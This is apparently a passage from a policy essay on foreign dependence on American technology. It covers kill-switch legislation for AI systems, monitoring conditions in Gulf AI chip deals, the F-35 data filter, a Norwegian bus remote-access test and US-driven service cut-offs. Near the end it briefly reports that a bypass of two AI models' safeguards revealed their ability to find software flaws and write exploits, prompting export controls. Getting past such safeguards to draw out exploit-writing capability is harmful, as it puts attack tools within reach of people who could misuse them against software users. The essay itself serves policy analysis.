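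The bill does not require a switch in any chip, in the United States or abroad. Its definition of an AI system includes hardware only if it operates autonomously by using AI, which would describe a robot better than a processor. The Secretary would have to update the main definitions every year and might try to widen them, but the required shutdown powers would still apply to AI systems. If an American company ran its model in a Malaysian data centre, an order could stop the model, but the chips would remain available for other work.

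The bill has no exception for customers outside the United States, so a foreign bank that relied on an American model could lose access to it along with everyone else. An order could also single out one account. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but only the company that received an order could appeal under the bill. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill does not list trade disputes among the incidents that justify an order, but "loss of control" is broad enough to worry a suspicious customer.

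Senator John Kennedy sought to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. The attempt failed, the Express Tribune reported on 17 September in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would place the duty on developers of advanced AI systems, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*. Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a bill from Representative Tom Kean and an executive order from California's governor, Gavin Newsom. They describe the switches in these proposals as ways to interrupt an AI system or restrict its actions during an incident.

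Bill Foster's planned licensing bill is the proposal most likely to reach chips in a host state, and the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not prevent it.

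## Gulf data centres: monitoring accepted in exchange for chips

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American oversight of AI data centres on their soil in order to get American chips. In late 2023 the United States had extended its export controls, effectively barring Nvidia's best chips from both countries, for fear that the chips would end up in China. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), this halted or delayed flagship projects and frustrated Gulf policymakers, who preferred American technology. Chinese companies offered the two countries AI platforms with few or no conditions.

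### From a ban to 35,000 chips

The main Emirati company is G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so G42's offers to Washington are probably close to what the Emirati government will accept. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that its security measures then helped it win American licences for Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, which gave Microsoft a view of G42's decisions and some influence over them.

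In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced a wider partnership. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents it as a framework for securing AI models, chips and data, with large investments in both countries. The partnership includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of that is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with partners including Oracle and Nvidia, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release.

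In October 2025 Washington approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies operating there, such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had promised to invest in the United States. On 19 November the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 buy chips of its own, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same allowance.

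The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with ongoing monitoring by BIS. The department did not publish the requirements, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute (2026) urged it to do so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the companies must report, what the reports contain or whether American inspectors have a right to enter the buildings. The statement is nearly all that is public about the Saudi terms.

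The allowance was small compared with the plans. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 would supply 7 per cent of one gigawatt and 1.4 per cent of the campus, although American tenants can bring their own chips. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, Humain plans to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. That would take about 17 approvals of the same size, and Washington could ask for something new each time.

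Delay is another form of leverage. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington (Almheiri 2026), records that advanced American chips arrived in the country in May 2026. That was a year after the partnership and six months after the approval. The Middle East Institute points out that AI chips are at peak performance only briefly before a newer generation replaces them, so a buyer who waits a year loses part of what it is paying for.

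### What G42 offered to show

G42 built its sites to reassure the US government. Semafor reports that it used only hardware from Western countries, to avoid a Chinese backdoor, and kept the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working there. It also monitors activity inside the data centres closely enough to notice changes in computing that might mean a customer is training a very large model.

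These measures let G42 monitor its customers, while a second system, the Common Operating Picture, would let Americans monitor G42 itself. G42 promises "continuous, verifiable visibility" into the location, control and authorised use of American AI chips, as well as formal channels to the regulators. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* adds that the company plans to build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

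It is less clear how much of the system is running. In March 2026 officials from both countries met to discuss export controls, and the State Department said afterwards that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system. By 1 July Almheiri wrote that it "gives" American partners this visibility. G42 may have finished the system in those three months, or the attaché may have been describing a plan.

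In its statement, the State Department also described the exchange as "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

The UAE had previously objected to foreign observation. Semafor traces G42's secure systems back to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that requires companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if the data is abroad. The UAE regarded this law, and similar Chinese ones, as eroding its sovereignty over data. That objection concerned the contents of customers' files, and a government can consistently refuse to show those while agreeing to show where its chips are. The promise to show "authorised use" comes closer to the older complaint, because someone has to learn what a customer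 is doing to judge whether it is allowed.

### Validated end users

BIS had already tried to write a similar exchange into its rules. A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that sellers can ship to it without a licence for each order. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* explains that the national version of this status required the company to be able to verify that its chips had not left the approved country. BIS named checks based on signal delay as one acceptable method. A company that failed would lose its easy route to new chips, but the arrangement would not stop its existing chips from working.

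Validated status was valuable because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended some form of restriction on AI chips to all but 18 countries. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries, for companies with a parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, and for the UAE. Most companies in Malaysia or India faced no licence requirement in practice, so validated status was worth little to them, whether or not its provisions also remain in the regulations.

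Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress wanted to extend the principle of accepting monitoring in exchange for chips. His rebuilding.tech article assumed that the 2025 limits would stand. Under those limits, companies in less trusted countries could receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this to 200 unless the chips had certified security features. By accepting a location check, each company could have received 1,500 more chips a year, worth about $37.5 million at the article's prices. Under Burga's draft, a chip could qualify either by proving its location or by slowing down when its operating licence was revoked. A host that disliked the risk of a slowdown could have chosen the location check instead. Its choice would have been better evidence than the Gulf agreements of whether it objected more to being watched or to being cut off.

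### An approval that expires in April 2027

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes traditional American allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the move to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

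Government agencies and eight listed American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay on the list, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the list.

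G42's approval is a company licence that expires, so BIS can end it by doing nothing. G42's installed chips would keep running, but it would need an export licence for new ones, as would any transfer of the old ones to an Emirati company that is not on the list. If G42 applies again, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. These officials would also handle any dispute with Abu Dhabi.

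Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that Washington has given away its control over computing power in return for very little. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier licences. Limits on using Emirati data centres remotely from China were also licence conditions, so they have lapsed too. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, maintains that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security.

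Leber and colleagues argue persuasively that Washington can see less than before, since American officials have lost reports that they could previously demand, although BIS does keep an export control officer in the UAE. But they overstate the loss of leverage. BIS still decides who is on the list, and G42 has a deadline. The July rule also took effect on the day BIS announced it, with no public consultation, and BIS could probably reverse it just as fast. Leber and colleagues also expect the decision to be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes.

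The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve companies in barred countries may also have restored some of the lost oversight. Approval under the July rule does not override controls on how a buyer uses its chips, so if the November requirement is such a control, it binds G42 even though G42 is on the list.

The condition that G42 become an American company could matter more than any of this. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Leber and colleagues expect this to give the US government greater oversight of its operations. An American G42 would presumably come under the Cloud Act, which the UAE had complained about. It would also have to obey if an American court or agency with the necessary legal power ordered it to switch off its chips in Abu Dhabi.

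### What each term gives Washington

| Term | Sight | Power to stop installed chips | Leverage over later supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies own chips in the UAE (October 2025) | Whatever the law lets officials demand from the owner | Probably, through an order to the owner | Strong |
| G42 and Humain may each buy 35,000 chips (November 2025) | Reports to BIS, with unpublished contents | None in the public terms | Strong, because their plans need many more chips |
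| G42 screens staff and isolates its machines | Little directly, since G42 does the watching | None | Weak |
| Common Operating Picture | Location, control and authorised use | None in G42's description | Moderate: a bad report could justify a refusal |
| G42's place on the approved list (July 2026) | Less than under the licences | None | Strong, at least until April 2027 |
| G42 becomes an American company | Company records, and perhaps customer data | Probably, through an order to G42 | Strong |

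American analysts have treated the leverage as a benefit of these agreements, in published work that a Gulf official worried about dependence could read. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes this plain in its title, and CSET warned that without "sustained U.S. leverage" the Gulf projects could become American in name only.

### Protection against dependence

Emirati officials say little in public about the risk of being cut off. Within weeks of an American order that led to the worldwide withdrawal of two leading AI models, Almheiri wrote that the UAE was "all in on the United States". *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats that episode as proof that access is revocable, but Almheiri's article does not mention the possibility of a cut-off.

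G42 and Humain have looked for chip suppliers other than Nvidia. G42 has worked with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, and Humain has agreements with AMD and Qualcomm. AMD's chips for Humain could draw up to a gigawatt by 2030. Having several suppliers protects both companies if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but not if Washington restricts exports, because all these suppliers are American and the same export controls apply to them.

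They have also bought stakes in the American industry. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) described Emirati investments in American data centres and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy. Almheiri lists investments in Anthropic and xAI, and reports that Core42 is tripling its data centre capacity in the United States. Investments on this scale give Washington something to lose in a dispute, but they also put Emirati property within reach of American courts and sanctions.

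American tenants may be better protection against a cutoff. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, and xAI is to be the first customer of a Humain data centre of roughly 500 megawatts. An American official who wanted to cut off chips to either site would have to explain the decision to an American AI company. The tenants would be less help in a dispute over G42's own chips, because Washington could refuse those while still supplying the tenants.

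Gulf investments outside the American industry are smaller. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris built around the French AI developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. Leber and colleagues interpret both investments as signs of interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. Neither gives a Gulf state its own supply of advanced AI chips. Delivery in stages does not protect the buyer either, because each pending stage gives it another reason to keep the US government satisfied.

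### Whether a cut-off is harder to accept

The Gulf agreements might suggest that host states will negotiate over being watched but not over being cut off, and the UAE's record supports the first part. The UAE's leading AI company offered to let a foreign government track its chips continuously, and the country's diplomats advertised the offer. The offer also counts against a prediction in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that tracking could push buyers in the Middle East and elsewhere towards suppliers with fewer ties to Washington. The French investments fit the prediction a little, but nothing connects them to tracking.

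There is no such evidence that the Gulf states refused to let Washington cut them off. The published terms do not include remote shutdown, but there is no public sign that Washington asked for it, so its absence does not show a refusal. The Gulf states did accept the power to cut them off in other forms. They took chips in small instalments, and the UAE let American companies own chips on its soil and apparently agreed to make its national AI company American.

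The Gulf states may not have felt free to refuse monitoring. Projects had already stalled under the 2023 controls, and by October 2025, according to Semafor, G42 had few security improvements left to offer. China could complain loudly about tracking because it had its own chipmakers to promote. A Gulf minister who said the same would have insulted the officials deciding on the country's licences. Any objection was therefore more likely to be made in private, and the lack of a public one proves little about whether Gulf governments objected.

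The UAE may also have given up less by accepting monitoring than other hosts would. G42 wants American customers, who have their own reasons to care who can enter its data centres, and it has to convince Congress that it has ended its Chinese ties. A host that used its chips for military work or expected a dispute with Washington would give up much more.

The UAE was in a stronger position by the time of the July 2026 rule, but the rule doesn't show whether the UAE had minded the security conditions or the licence applications more. The conditions were part of the licences, so the UAE was freed from both at once. If G42 secured permanent approval and still kept the Common Operating Picture running, that would be better evidence.

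## The F-35 fighter and Chinese electric buses

The Gulf agreements leave it unclear whether monitoring or dependence troubled the hosts more. The two complaints are easier to separate with the American F-35 fighter. Foreign buyers objected for years to the data the aircraft sent to the United States, and obtained a way to filter it. Then, in 2025, many Europeans began to worry that Washington could ground the aircraft. The complaints can also be separated with Chinese electric buses. A Norwegian operator tested one for both spying and remote control, and the results differed.

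### What the F-35 sent to Texas

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the US military and 19 foreign partners or customers. Air forces used a ground system called ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), which Lockheed is now replacing, to order spare parts, guide repairs, plan missions and debrief pilots. FlightGlobal reported in 2016 that ALIS required each jet to transmit data automatically during and after every flight to a hub in Fort Worth, Texas. The data included readings from the aircraft's health monitors and each pilot's training and flight logs.

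Lockheed wanted the data for maintenance, but the data could also show the company and the US military when and where a country's F-35s were flying, according to Defense News (2019). ALIS also handled mission recordings, which TWZ's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions To Stop Jet's Computer From Sharing Their Secrets* warned might contain flight paths, video and the positions of friendly and enemy radars. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence raises a milder version of the same problem.

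Australia reviewed the security of ALIS data in 2013. In 2017 an Italian air force officer said that Italy wanted to keep its sovereignty over some information, "avoiding any unnecessary disclosure". Israel Defense's *Norway* reported that Norwegian officials had "caught" one of their jets sending sensitive data to Lockheed. The system was designed to send that data, and FlightGlobal had described this the year before, though the word "caught" suggests the transmission was secret. Lars Gjemble, a consultant at Norway's defence ministry, compared the move from the older F-16 to the F-35 with swapping an old Nokia for an iPhone X, which has more features and therefore more data to protect.

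At least two partner countries went further and threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the United States dealt with the problem, according to Pentagon documents that Defense News obtained. The documents do not name the countries, and Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then ran the programme, said he had never heard of such a threat. The documents also describe the American armed services as "ambivalent" about the issue. The Pentagon listed the problem as a deficiency only in December 2016, but put it in the most serious category.

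### The filter

The remedy was a software filter at the point where a partner's national network connects to the American hub. Under the 2016 plan, the filter would let the partner inspect messages in both directions and block, change or delay any it considered sensitive. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed a contract worth about $26 million to develop it, and the foreign partners paid for it. Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had a version by June 2019. Lockheed planned a later version that would separate the releasable parts of a message from the rest.

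A buyer that withholds more data from its supplier may get worse support. Defense News explained that a country might have to carry out extra inspections, because Lockheed could no longer see which parts were wearing out. The company would also find it harder to supply spares on time, which would keep more jets on the ground.

Norway and Italy also wanted control over their mission data files, which tell the aircraft what threats to look for and how to recognise them. They set up a joint laboratory to write their own, but it is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Aronson explains in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* that US policy requires the files to be developed inside the United States. The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted* (2021) nevertheless called the product "sovereign mission data". An Italian team of eight has since completed its own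 file, with American training and advice. Italy may now have more control over what goes into its files, but its staff need access to an American base to write them.

### The kill-switch debate of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and newspapers across Europe asked whether he could also switch off his allies' fighters. *Can the US turn off European weapons?* (Youboox, 2025) reports that the head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt gave the idea some support in the newspaper *Bild*. Nobody produced evidence of a device that could do this.

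The denials came quickly but differed in strength. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, as saying "We have no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence department went further. In a statement that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, it said that remotely controlling or blocking the aircraft was impossible and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Later that month the Pentagon office that runs the programme said "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025).

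Finland's air force commander gave the same assurance in Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Air Force commander confirms F-35 programme on track* and said similar rumours had circulated when Finland bought its American Hornet fighters. Britain's defence ministry rejected the claim in February 2026, asserting "Operational Sovereignty/Freedom of Action" over the aircraft, according to UK Defence Journal.

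These statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The governments had all committed large sums to the F-35, so they had a reason to defend the purchase, and Finland and Switzerland had not yet received any of their jets. None of the statements described a test, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed that a test could hardly have settled the question. Specialists who were willing to criticise the programme offer better support. One of them, Justin Bronk, an air power researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, also concluded that no kill switch exists, but in *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* he called this "only partial comfort" (Bronk, 2025).

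### Grounding a fleet without a switch

Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, the think tank whose chip proposal Chinese state media had cited, told Breaking Defense that Washington could disable a foreign F-35 fleet by stopping its support. The jets would soon be hard to keep flying without maintenance and spare parts. They could still fly without software updates, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

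Buyers cannot easily replace this support. Many of the aircraft's electronic units are sealed, so owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. In June 2025 the British government told Parliament that Lockheed and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, run the global pool of spares and decide where particular parts go (Parallel Parliament, *F-35 Aircraft: Spare Parts*, 2025). Mission data depends on work in the United States. TWZ also cites the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, who says Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and Washington gave a final refusal in 2009.

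How soon a cut-off would hurt depends on what the owner wants the jets to do. A Swiss government factsheet, VBS's *Faktenblatt Air2030* (2023), says the country could protect its airspace and keep training pilots for at least six months with its borders closed and no spare parts from abroad. That is much longer than Pettyjohn's "quickly" suggests. The mission probably explains part of the difference, since a jet patrolling over the Alps needs less information about enemy radars than one attacking a defended target. The factsheet also acknowledges that complete independence from the manufacturer and its home country is impossible.

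In 2019 the United States, with support from other partners, expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Turkey had already paid for jets and parts that it never received. Turkish companies had made components for the F-35 for years, but this did not protect the country, and the programme removed them from its supply chain. Gulf investors who hope that stakes in American industry will make a cut-off too damaging for the United States might also find themselves unprotected, although buying Russian missiles was a far greater provocation than a trade dispute.

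Israel has the most freedom of any foreign F-35 operator. It negotiated the right to fly outside ALIS, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

Bronk makes a good argument against worrying too much about the F-35 in particular. A US government that cut off an ally's jets during a war would be trying to stop that ally from defending itself. Most European members of NATO also rely on American munitions and on American forces to suppress air defences, so losing their F-35s would be only one of their problems. He still favours greater European independence in the long term, but for now he advises European countries to buy American weapons, including the F-35, where they have no effective alternative.

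### Did the filter reduce the later fear?

There is little sign that it did. Britain had the filter by 2019, yet in January 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking whether the Royal Air Force's jets contained a kill switch. The Netherlands had also isolated some of its sensitive data, yet in February 2026 its state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, was explaining what the country could do if American software updates stopped. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he told a Dutch podcast, meaning that the owner could make it accept unauthorised software. He did not say how. Trevithick (2026) pointed out in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that a jailbroken jet would still need American spare parts, and that the jailbreak might prompt Washington to withhold them.

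The filter offers some protection against one kind of cut-off, because it was also designed to inspect incoming messages and might catch a harmful instruction sent through the logistics network. But it cannot supply updates or spare parts that the United States withholds. TWZ said in 2018 that most users would depend on ALIS even with the filter.

Official reassurances treated being watched and being cut off as separate matters. The 2023 Swiss factsheet said that Switzerland decides which data it shares, and gave the six-month figure as a separate point. Neither the Swiss rebuttal of March 2025 nor the programme office's statement cited the filter as a reason not to fear a switch.

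The fear of being cut off might have been worse without the data filter. The pause in aid to Ukraine was such a shock that even a useful filter might have made no visible difference, and several of the most worried countries had no F-35s to use it on. Portugal was reconsidering its options and had not committed to a new fighter. Canada was reviewing most of an order for nearly 90 jets during a trade war with the United States. Still, complaints about data hardly featured in the 2025 debate, either because the filter had largely settled them or because a larger worry had displaced them. In either case, the fear of being cut off persisted even though there was a remedy for being watched.

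### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, published the results of its bus test in late October 2025. It compared a brand-new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, with a three-year-old one from VDL, a Dutch manufacturer. The test took place that summer, according to EVMagz, which puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at around 850. The exercise was called "Lion Cage" and was held at a mountain facility at Franzefoss in Sandvika, according to Bus-News. The rock blocked external signals, so the testers could examine the buses in isolation from outside networks (Fortune, 2025).

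*We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, by the operator Ruter, describes two scenarios, the first of which is surveillance. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so Ruter saw no risk that they would transmit pictures or video. Other data could still have left the Yutong bus, because the manufacturer had remote access for diagnostics.

The second scenario was someone controlling a bus from outside. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, so a technician had to connect to it physically. Yutong could connect to each of its buses over the mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card, and reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable.

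This was an inference from the access Ruter had found. Ruter did not report stopping a bus remotely or finding a device built for that purpose, and ScandAsia also describes a theoretical pathway. The connection existed for updates and maintenance, but it reached a system the bus needs in order to move.

The buses also differed in age, so the test does not show that Chinese manufacturers have more control over their vehicles than European manufacturers do. A new European bus with over-the-air updates might have given its maker similar access. The results do show that the danger extended beyond the manufacturer. Experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used. Before the platform's provider fixed them, an intruder might have been able to exploit the platform without Yutong's help.

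### Yutong's answer and Ruter's remedies

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it stores encrypted data from vehicles in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt and uses it only for maintenance and to improve performance. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls.

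Storing the data in Frankfurt addresses part of the complaint about being watched, but it doesn't affect whether someone can stop a bus. The promise about updates is more relevant, but it covers how Yutong uses its access, while Ruter was describing how far that access extends. If Ruter is right that the connection leads to the battery and power controls, "technically impossible" is too strong, because a company can honestly promise never to send a harmful command and still be able to send one.

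Ruter could limit outside access to the bus without deciding whether to trust Yutong. The bus's systems were only loosely connected to one another, and a single link joined the critical ones to the outside world, so the bus was easy to isolate. Ruter could also delay incoming signals and study an update before it reached the vehicle. It began setting up such mechanisms, along with firewalls to keep control local, and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases.

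It also wanted national rules soon. It said that today's buses have roughly the functions of a 2016 car, and that later models with more driver assistance and more tightly connected systems will be harder to secure. In November 2025, authorities in Denmark and Britain also began examining whether Yutong could access the buses on their roads remotely.

### How far the comparisons reach

| | F-35 | Yutong bus | AI chip |
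|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker can learn | Condition of the jet and details of its flights, unless the buyer filters them | Diagnostic data, but no camera images | Whatever the attestation and monitoring software sends |
| Remote stop | No evidence of one | Possible in theory | Largely unavailable on current chips |
| Use without the maker's support | At least six months of air defence, by the Swiss estimate | Normal service without the data link, while spares last | Existing work can continue, without security fixes or new drivers |
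| Strongest leverage | Spares, repairs and mission data | Spares and repairs | Next year's chips |

The F-35 supports the view that a host can gain control of its data and remain just as exposed to a cut-off. The case is fairly strong because the remedy for data collection was in service years before the fear of a cut-off peaked. It also shows that most of the problem can remain even if the supplier truthfully denies having a kill switch. If Nvidia proved that its chips contain no such switch, a host state would be in much the same position as an F-35 buyer who believes the Pentagon's denial.

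But an installed chip depends less on its supplier's continued support than a fighter does. It has no equivalent of a mission data file, which needs updating as adversaries move their radars, so it can go on running the same model after its supplier stops helping. Switzerland expects to fly its F-35s into the 2060s, which gives Washington decades of influence through repairs and updates. An AI chip falls behind newer generations far sooner, so its supplier has leverage when the owner needs a replacement, at a time when a fighter bought alongside it is still fairly new.

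Bronk's reassurance doesn't apply well to chips either. Cutting off an ally's fighters in wartime would mean the collapse of the alliance, whereas the 2023 limits on chip sales to the Gulf involved no such break. F-35 partners also had some bargaining power over data because they helped pay for the programme and Lockheed wanted their maintenance records. A foreign cloud company that refuses to run Nvidia's monitoring software has much less bargaining power.

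The bus case is more encouraging about remote disablement. Ruter found a way an outsider might stop the bus, and could block it without the manufacturer's permission. A data centre can similarly isolate its chips, unless they need a licence from outside. However, studying an update is harder without the firmware's source code.

The similarity weakens over time. A bus without its data link can carry the same passengers on the same route next year, and it needs the manufacturer mainly for parts. An isolated chip also keeps working, but without updates, and its operator must eventually buy faster chips to keep up with competitors. Ruter can also write its security requirements into the next tender and buy from another company if Yutong refuses to meet them, whereas buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives.

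## American software and AI models withdrawn from foreign users

Ruter found that a bus manufacturer could in theory stop its vehicles, but foreign users of American software and AI models have actually lost service. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account, and Microsoft suspended service to an Indian oil company. In 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers worldwide. In each case a government had made it illegal, or at least risky, for the supplier to continue, and the cutoff did not require a switch in a chip.

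### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Trump (2025) responded in February with *Executive Order 14203*, which imposed sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets a president who has declared a national emergency block foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. The first person sanctioned was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who is British.

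Several provisions of the order matter to anyone who relies on an American supplier:

- Americans may not provide goods or services to a sanctioned person, or for that person's benefit.
- The ban applies "notwithstanding any contract" signed earlier.
- It covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of American companies, so it makes no difference if the customer's contract is with a European subsidiary.
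- The US government can also sanction a foreigner who gives a sanctioned person "technological support".
- The government need not warn anyone before adding them to the list.

*Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to ICC staff, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both can be true, because an organisation can keep its service while one person loses an account. Microsoft did not say in the statement who disconnected him. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

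In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, went further and told MPs that ending the service had been the court's decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP said Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, he replied "We did", but repeated that the court decides which of its staff keep their accounts. This conflicts with what ICC staff told Quell, and the court's spokesperson declined to comment at the time, so it remains unclear who closed the account.

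Whether Microsoft or the court in The Hague closed the account matters less to a state that fears being cut off than the argument suggests. Either a supplier obeyed a foreign order, or a customer closed the account itself, presumably to protect the service for everyone else.

The court then planned to replace Microsoft's products on about 1,800 workstations with openDesk, a German open-source office suite, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). It had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Its deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, described the preparations as a "buffer" against sanctions. They also included emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and the court had paid staff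 months in advance in case its payroll failed.

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials to the International Criminal Court itself. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke of "crippling its ability to operate". Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) says American companies have six months to end their business with the court. Reports differ on how the sanctions affect software. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026) says they cut the court off from American technology companies, while Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) mentions an exemption for information technology services.

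Until early April 2027, a 180-day licence allows the transactions needed to keep the court running. The State Department said this gives the court's member countries time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The US government can end the permission by letting it expire, as it can with a chip licence that has an end date.

### An Indian refinery and a European law

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns just over 49 per cent of it, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new set of sanctions against Russia. Four days later Microsoft suspended the company's services, including email. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for. It argued in the Delhi High Court that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft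 restored the services by 30 July, before the court had to decide.

The pressure on Microsoft came from the EU, not from India or the United States. EU sanctions do not bind an Indian company in India, but they do bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries, which may explain its caution. India's foreign ministry had already said that the country does not recognise unilateral sanctions, but Nayara still lost its email. A third government's laws can therefore affect the customers of an American supplier that has subsidiaries in that government's territory.

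The quick restoration offers a host state some reassurance. India is a large market, and an Indian court could have disrupted Microsoft's business there. But Microsoft restored the service without a court ruling, so no one can say how much the lawsuit contributed. The case also does not show that a host state's court could defeat an order from the US government, because there was no such order.

### Two AI models withdrawn from everyone

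On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export needs a licence. The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute also behind the licences for chips. The letter covered two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

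The US government reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. Lawyers noted that this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Until then, using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export.

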